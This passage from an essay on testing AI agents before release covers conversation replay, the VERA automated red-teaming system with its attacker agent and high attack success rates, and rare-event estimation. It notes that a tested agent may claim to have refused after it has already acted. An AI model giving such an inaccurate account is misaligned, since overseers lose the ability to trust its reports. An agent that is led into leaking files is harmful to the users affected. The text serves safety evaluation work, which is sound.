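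Replaying past conversations could let a provider test an agent on a hundred thousand realistic tasks without putting anyone at risk, but those conversations rarely contain new combinations. If a company launches mailbox access on Monday, no conversation from the previous week includes a mailbox search. The company could replay those conversations with the mailbox switched on, and the agent might search it while answering a question about hotels. But the people who wrote the messages didn't know they could ask for help with their email. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method can handle sudden changes in what an agent can do, and they list new connectors as one thing that can make past traffic unrepresentative.

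The main study also left out business accounts, outside developers' agents and conversations with attached files, where many unusual configurations are likely to be. Estimates based on old data can be less accurate, even for ordinary chat. When OpenAI replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. OpenAI notes that people's use of AI has changed since then.

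OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions is below that limit if sessions average more than two messages.

### Searching for dangerous combinations automatically

A provider can also test for dangerous behavior directly instead of sampling ordinary use. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERA, a system that read about 800 research papers and compiled lists of 124 harms, 77 ways of attacking an agent and 30 settings in which agents work, such as email or online payments.

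Choosing one item from each list gives 286,440 possible combinations. VERA tries ten settings for each pair of harm and attack, and discards combinations that make no sense or repeat others. This left 39,078 candidate tests, from which Feng and colleagues kept 1,600 that a computer could run and check. For each test, the system sets up an isolated environment with, for example, an invented mailbox, and a second agent tries for up to ten turns to get the agent being tested to cause the harm. A program then checks what happened, because an agent may claim to have refused after it has acted.

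The attacks succeeded 90.6 percent of the time when the attacker wrote the user's messages and 93.9 percent when it could also alter what the tools returned. These rates are much higher than those in Anthropic's browser tests, mainly because the attacker here also plays the user. The models Feng and colleagues list, such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, are no longer the strongest. None of them is a Claude model, although Claude Code was one of the four agent programs tested.

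Automated search of this kind can find in a few days failures that a thousand testers using the agent normally might never trigger. But VERA combines one harm, one attack and one setting, and doesn't systematically vary which affordances are on. Its test environment includes email, payments, messaging, code hosting and web search, so an interaction between two of them could turn up, but the design doesn't ensure it. The lists also come from published work, and a new category needs support from at least five papers or attack scenarios, so an interaction that nobody has described yet would appear only by luck. A high success rate also doesn't show how often the harm would happen in normal use, so a provider still needs trials or simulations to estimate that.

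### Errors that can be undone and errors that can't

The harm from missing a rare interaction depends on whether people can recover from its effects. Suppose an agent enters a meeting on the wrong day once in 100,000 sessions. At 10 million sessions a day, the provider would receive up to 100 complaints on the first day, and it could fix the fault while users corrected their calendars. A small trial would have missed the problem, but learning about it after release would do little harm.

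If the agent instead sends someone's medical file to a stranger, the first report comes only after that person has been harmed. A gradual release still limits the number of victims. At 10,000 sessions a day, a leak that occurs once in 100,000 sessions happens about every ten days. If the provider needs a week to trace the cause and withdraw the feature, the leak will probably affect one or two people, compared with about 700 at full scale.

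Even this benefit disappears when a harm is so severe that one case is too many. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance could still happen many times if a billion people ran agents continuously. Ruling out a higher rate with the rule of three would take 3 billion sessions without an incident, or 300 days at 10 million sessions a day, so the trial would have to be as large as the public release.

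Yang and colleagues propose a way to estimate such small probabilities without waiting for the event. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces the event often, then correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered copy produces the event in one output in ten, and each of those outputs is 100 million times less likely from the original model, the original rate is one in a billion. For some of the rarest events they tested, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But they used two small language models and fixed prompts, and they had to define the event beforehand. Nobody has shown that the method works for a modern agent with a dozen tools.

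A provider can make some otherwise irreversible errors recoverable. It can keep deleted mail in a bin for 30 days or delay large payments by a day, which gives users time to notice mistakes and lets the provider learn from them safely after release. But it can't undo a leak once a stranger has read a medical file, so it has to prevent the leak, for example by barring an agent that has just read a stranger's text from sending files to a new address.
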